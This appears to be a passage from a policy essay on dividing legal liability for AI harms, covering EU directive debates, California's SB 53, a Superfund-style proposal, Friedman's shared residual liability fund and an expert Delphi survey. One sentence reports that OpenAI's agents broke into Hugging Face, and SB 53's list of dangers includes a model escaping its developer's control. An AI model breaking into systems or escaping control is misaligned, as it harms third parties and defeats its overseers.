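*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the argument resumed in Parliament on 22 October 2026, when lawmakers called for the directive's revival. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had been reluctant, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, argues that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

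Supporters of a new law also want it to cover models before release. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch Green lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak called for liability during testing and development. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive may not cover such incidents, because it exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right lawmaker, opposed new rules and said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

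Reviving the old proposal would make it easier for victims to win a case against an AI company. But its main provisions concerned proof, so it would not determine how to divide the damages among B, F and D.

Suing across borders is harder still. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is liable too.

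### Material contribution in the United States

California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a developer's model could "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

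Material contribution is a yes-or-no test, so it does not produce a share. Several developers can meet it for the same disaster, just as the NESS test can identify several causes. This makes it broader than Meta's with-and-without test. If an attacker uses two models and either alone would have been enough, both may have contributed materially.

The law mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties if they break the rules. This doesn't require a percentage at which a contribution becomes material, and the law does not give one. It also has no rule for dividing damages after a catastrophe, and it covers only developers of frontier models, so many fine-tuners and deployers fall outside it.

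US courts are applying general liability law to individual harms. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide involving a Character.AI chatbot, Hilbert notes, a ruling kept Google as a defendant even though it had not deployed the chatbot. The claim was that Google had contributed foundational technology while knowing the risks. The ruling did not decide what share Google would owe.

In October 2026, Hilbert suggested Superfund as one possible model for such chains. Each contributing company would be liable for its share, and a company that thought it owed less would have to prove it. Shifting the burden of proof would give companies a reason to keep detailed records and disclose them. But Hilbert gives no formula for the shares. The suggestion is also milder than Superfund's usual rule, under which a company that cannot justify dividing the liability may have to pay for everything.

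### When one company cannot pay

No rule for dividing damages helps victims if the companies cannot pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Because a company cannot pay more than it owns, it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay what the responsible developer cannot. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a regulator could approximate from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion and the responsible developer can pay $200 billion. To cover the remaining $800 billion, three other developers with riskiness scores of 5, 3 and 2 would owe $400 billion, $240 billion and $160 billion.

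This is modeled on the US state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Friedman argues that developers would then monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common precautions, because each would have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. Developers also know more than regulators and can act faster.

The scheme identifies the responsible company but does not otherwise try to measure who caused the disaster. The other companies pay for risks they did not create, in return for the protection the fund gives the public. The scheme therefore resembles insurance more than a charge based on causal shares.

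The proposed formula also weakens the scheme's reward for safety. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but installing a better filter does not reduce a company's computing power, parameters or revenue. A careful developer with a large model could owe more than a reckless one with a small model. To reward care, the formula would need a measure of safeguards, such as independent test results. A simple formula does have one advantage over the Shapley value, which is that companies cannot change their combined bill by merging or splitting if scores rise in proportion to the formula's inputs.

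Another worry is that a developer will take more risks if its rivals cover the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it can before the others pay anything. A regulator might not want to bankrupt a company that is close to an important safety advance, so the others could instead cover damages above a fixed sum and be repaid by the responsible company over time.

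The scheme would still have limits. A disaster on the scale of the pandemic could bankrupt the whole industry. The other developers also have little to fear if courts rarely find anyone liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

Hilbert mentions two other ways of pooling the cost. Vaccine makers pay a tax on every dose into a US compensation fund, and nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar tax on AI use could fund compensation without anyone dividing the blame. But if every developer paid the same rate per query, developers would not pay less for making their models safer.

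### Whom experts hold responsible

Some of these choices depend on opinion as well as calculation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

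Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. Companies that provide computing power or data received comparatively low ratings. Many experts reasoned that prevention works best near the start of the chain, before a model reaches thousands of deployers.

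This supports charging base-model providers more than the precedence rule would, but it does not show how large their causal share is. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm), and they acknowledge that they asked for only one overall rating. A government can therefore receive a 5 because it has the power and duty to regulate, even if it has done nothing to create the risk.

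Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements as largely normative, which also makes them different in kind from disagreements about risk estimates. For example, whether a computing provider should answer for what its customers build depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes, and more data would not settle the question.

The ratings cannot be used as percentages either, because several groups can receive a 5 for the same risk and a 4 does not mean twice as much responsibility as a 2. In a survey meant to guide charges, experts would have to assess causal influence separately and divide a fixed total among the companies.
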